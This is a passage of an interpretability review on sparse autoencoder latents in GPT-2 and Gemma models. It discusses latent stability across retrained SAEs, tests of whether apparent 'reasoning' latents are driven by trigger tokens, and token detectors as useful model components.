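Another way to look for structure in the model is to retrain the SAE and see which latents reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values.

They call a latent in one SAE stable if at least 95% of the other 95 SAEs contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, and unstable if at most 5% do. About half of that SAE's latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

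Stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Since 64 of the 16,384 latents were active at a time, the overall mean was 0.39%, so unstable latents fired less than half as often as the average latent. Rarity is weak evidence of instability here, but these group averages don't show how well a single latent's frequency predicts its stability.

Token entropy was less informative, because both groups contained low-entropy and high-entropy latents. At the low end, a stable latent might respond to the word "lock" and an unstable one to words that begin with "Tro". At the high end, stable latents tended to represent concepts that many words can express, while some unstable ones responded to punctuation or formatting. Knowing only that a latent had few trigger tokens was therefore not enough to tell whether it was stable.

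This is corpus entropy, which can't be calculated from the strongest examples. Its maximum is about 1.3 bits lower for a latent with 0.18/0.44 (about 41%) as many firings, but this matters only for latents that rarely fire on the same token twice.

The explanations differ between stable and unstable latents. Among explanations with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. Given only the explanations of 100 latents it had not been shown before, half from each group, GPT-5 assigned 88 to the correct group. The kind of token pattern therefore seems to matter more than the number of tokens, with latents for whole words and constructions more stable than latents for word fragments.

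Stable latents also had higher detection scores, and the share with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as large. That ratio should be treated with some caution because the test had only 14 passages per latent, so a single mistake lowers the score from 1 to 0.93. According to the paper, 12 of the 14 came from the samples of activating text and 2 were random. A judge who always answered "yes" would then score about 86%, above the 82% average the paper reports for a standard SAE. Either the judge did worse than always answering "yes", or the paper swapped the counts of activating and random passages.

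Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the reconstruction. To make up for the difference in frequency, they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's next-token predictions.

Unstable latents may still describe real structure in the model. Their individual directions depend on the random start and so change between runs, but together they span nearly the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 80 ordinary directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary directions almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane almost equally well.

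The strongest result on this question comes from repeating the experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2. Detection scores could still be high, as in Heap and colleagues' study, but most of this model's latents were unstable. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which detection scores did not reliably do.

The low stability is surprising, since the token vectors of a random model stay the same from one SAE to the next. It may be because GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so many tokens have to share a latent and each SAE may group them differently. SAEs with more latents than tokens might find the same token detectors every time, and stability would then no longer identify a random model. Nobody seems to have tested this.

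Stability also depends on the type of SAE. At a similar number of active latents, 9.8% of latents in TopK SAEs were unstable, compared with 0.3% in ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, though the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Measuring stability requires training several SAEs and can't be done from stored records.

### Inserting the trigger tokens

A common way to find latents that represent reasoning is to compare activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text and keep the latents that differ most. But these solutions often contain words such as "wait" and "let", so the method would also keep a latent that only detects one of those words.

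Ma and colleagues selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in each of several models and layers, using two collections of reasoning text. For 30% to 78% of the selected latents, depending on the model, layer and collection, more than half of the latent's activation fell on its top 30 tokens. These percentages don't apply to SAE latents in general, because the selection favored latents for words common in reasoning.

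The share comes from activations over whole samples of text, not from the strongest examples. For this analysis, Ma and colleagues rank tokens by mean activation rather than total activation, so a common token with moderate activation may miss the top 30. Ranking by total would give an equal or higher share.

To test whether the tokens alone are enough, they inserted them into text without reasoning. In the simplest version, they put three of the latent's top tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. Other versions inserted short phrases or added the words that usually come before the token. They compared the highest activation in each text with and without the insertion, using Cohen's *d*:

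*d* = (mean with insertion − mean without) / pooled standard deviation

A latent counts as token-driven if *d* is at least 0.8 for the most effective version, and as weakly token-driven if *d* is at least 0.2 but below 0.8. In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the selected latents were at least weakly token-driven, and between 23% and 66% reached the higher threshold. In the one setting where Ma and colleagues break down the results by version, placing the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of latents, so natural context was evidently not needed.

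The results allow a comparison that the paper doesn't make. If a large top-30 share meant that a latent depends on its tokens, settings with more large-share latents should also have more token-driven latents.

| Model and layer | Share above 0.5: s1K | Share above 0.5: General Inquiry | Token-driven: s1K | Token-driven: General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 41% | 73% | 54% | 47% |
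| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 30% | 73% | 23% | 33% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 41% | 78% | 38% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 32% | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 47% | 69% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 48% | 71% | 66% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 52% | 69% | 46% | 25% |

In all seven rows, activation was more concentrated on General Inquiry than on s1K, but in six of them token-driven latents were more common on s1K. The two collections led to different selections of latents, so this is weak evidence about single latents, but it suggests that the two measures capture different properties. For example, a latent may fire on hundreds of words, three of which activate it wherever they appear. Another may fire on only a few words, and only in the right context.

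The injection test also has weaknesses. Cohen's *d* measures the change in activation relative to its usual variation, not relative to how strongly the latent fires on reasoning. If a latent averages 0.1 on ordinary text and 0.4 after the insertion, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, *d* is about 1.2, and the latent counts as token-driven even if real reasoning raises it to 10. Taking the best of several versions of the insertion also makes it easier to reach the lowest threshold by chance.

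The results were much weaker in Gemma 2, where at most 8% of the selected latents were token-driven. Most were weakly token-driven or didn't respond clearly to the insertions.

Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro up to ten rounds to write counterexamples for each latent that the tokens didn't activate. These were ordinary text that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 latents tested this way in the main experiments qualified as a reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic wording.

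That result is striking, but the test is very strict. Even latents with high explanation scores sometimes fail to fire on new text that people judge similar to the latents' examples. A determined writer could probably find a few court reports that don't activate latent B. It would help to know how many latents with an undisputed meaning pass the same test.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a difference in a latent's activation between two kinds of text only suggests a hypothesis about the latent, and that one should try to refute it before calling the latent a representation of reasoning. They add that they tested only single latents, so reasoning could still be spread over many of them.

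### Token detectors as useful parts of a model

Token detectors are more than artifacts, because a model has to keep track of the current token to predict the next one, and a latent that represents that token accurately describes part of the model's activity. Heap and colleagues similarly argue that a random network performs a simple form of computation when it passes on the structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation correctly. However, a latent for "river" is not evidence that the model has a concept of rivers.

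Token identity also remains easy to find well into the model. In the discussion under the online version of *Tokenized SAEs*, its developers report comparing activations at the end of 128-token prompts with the learned vectors in their table. At layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, the closest of the 50,257 vectors was the one for the actual last token 88% to 98% of the time.

One reader there argued that such vectors are useful for tracing circuits, the chains of components through which a model computes something. If a later latent reads from the vector for "river", it gets only the information that the current token is "river", so nobody has to work out what the vector means. The same reader added that if several tokens have nearly the same vector, the later latent gets only the information that one of them is present. This is common, since the typical vector in the table has a cosine of 0.89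 with its nearest neighbor, which is often another spelling of the same word.

Removing a token detector tests whether a trained model uses it. Cho and colleagues' removal experiments suggest that many such latents affect the model's output, though mostly only slightly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing their stable group of latents, which includes latents for single words, had a larger effect than removing the unstable group. But they didn't remove the narrow latents separately, so their result doesn't show how much of the effect came from those.

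A broader latent can also use token information. The token table's developers had earlier tried SAEs that removed the single-token directions before the encoder. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge normally fires on each of the words "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", with the help of the preceding text. Without the token directions, latents like this tended not to fire directly on the relevant words, which made the latents harder to interpret.
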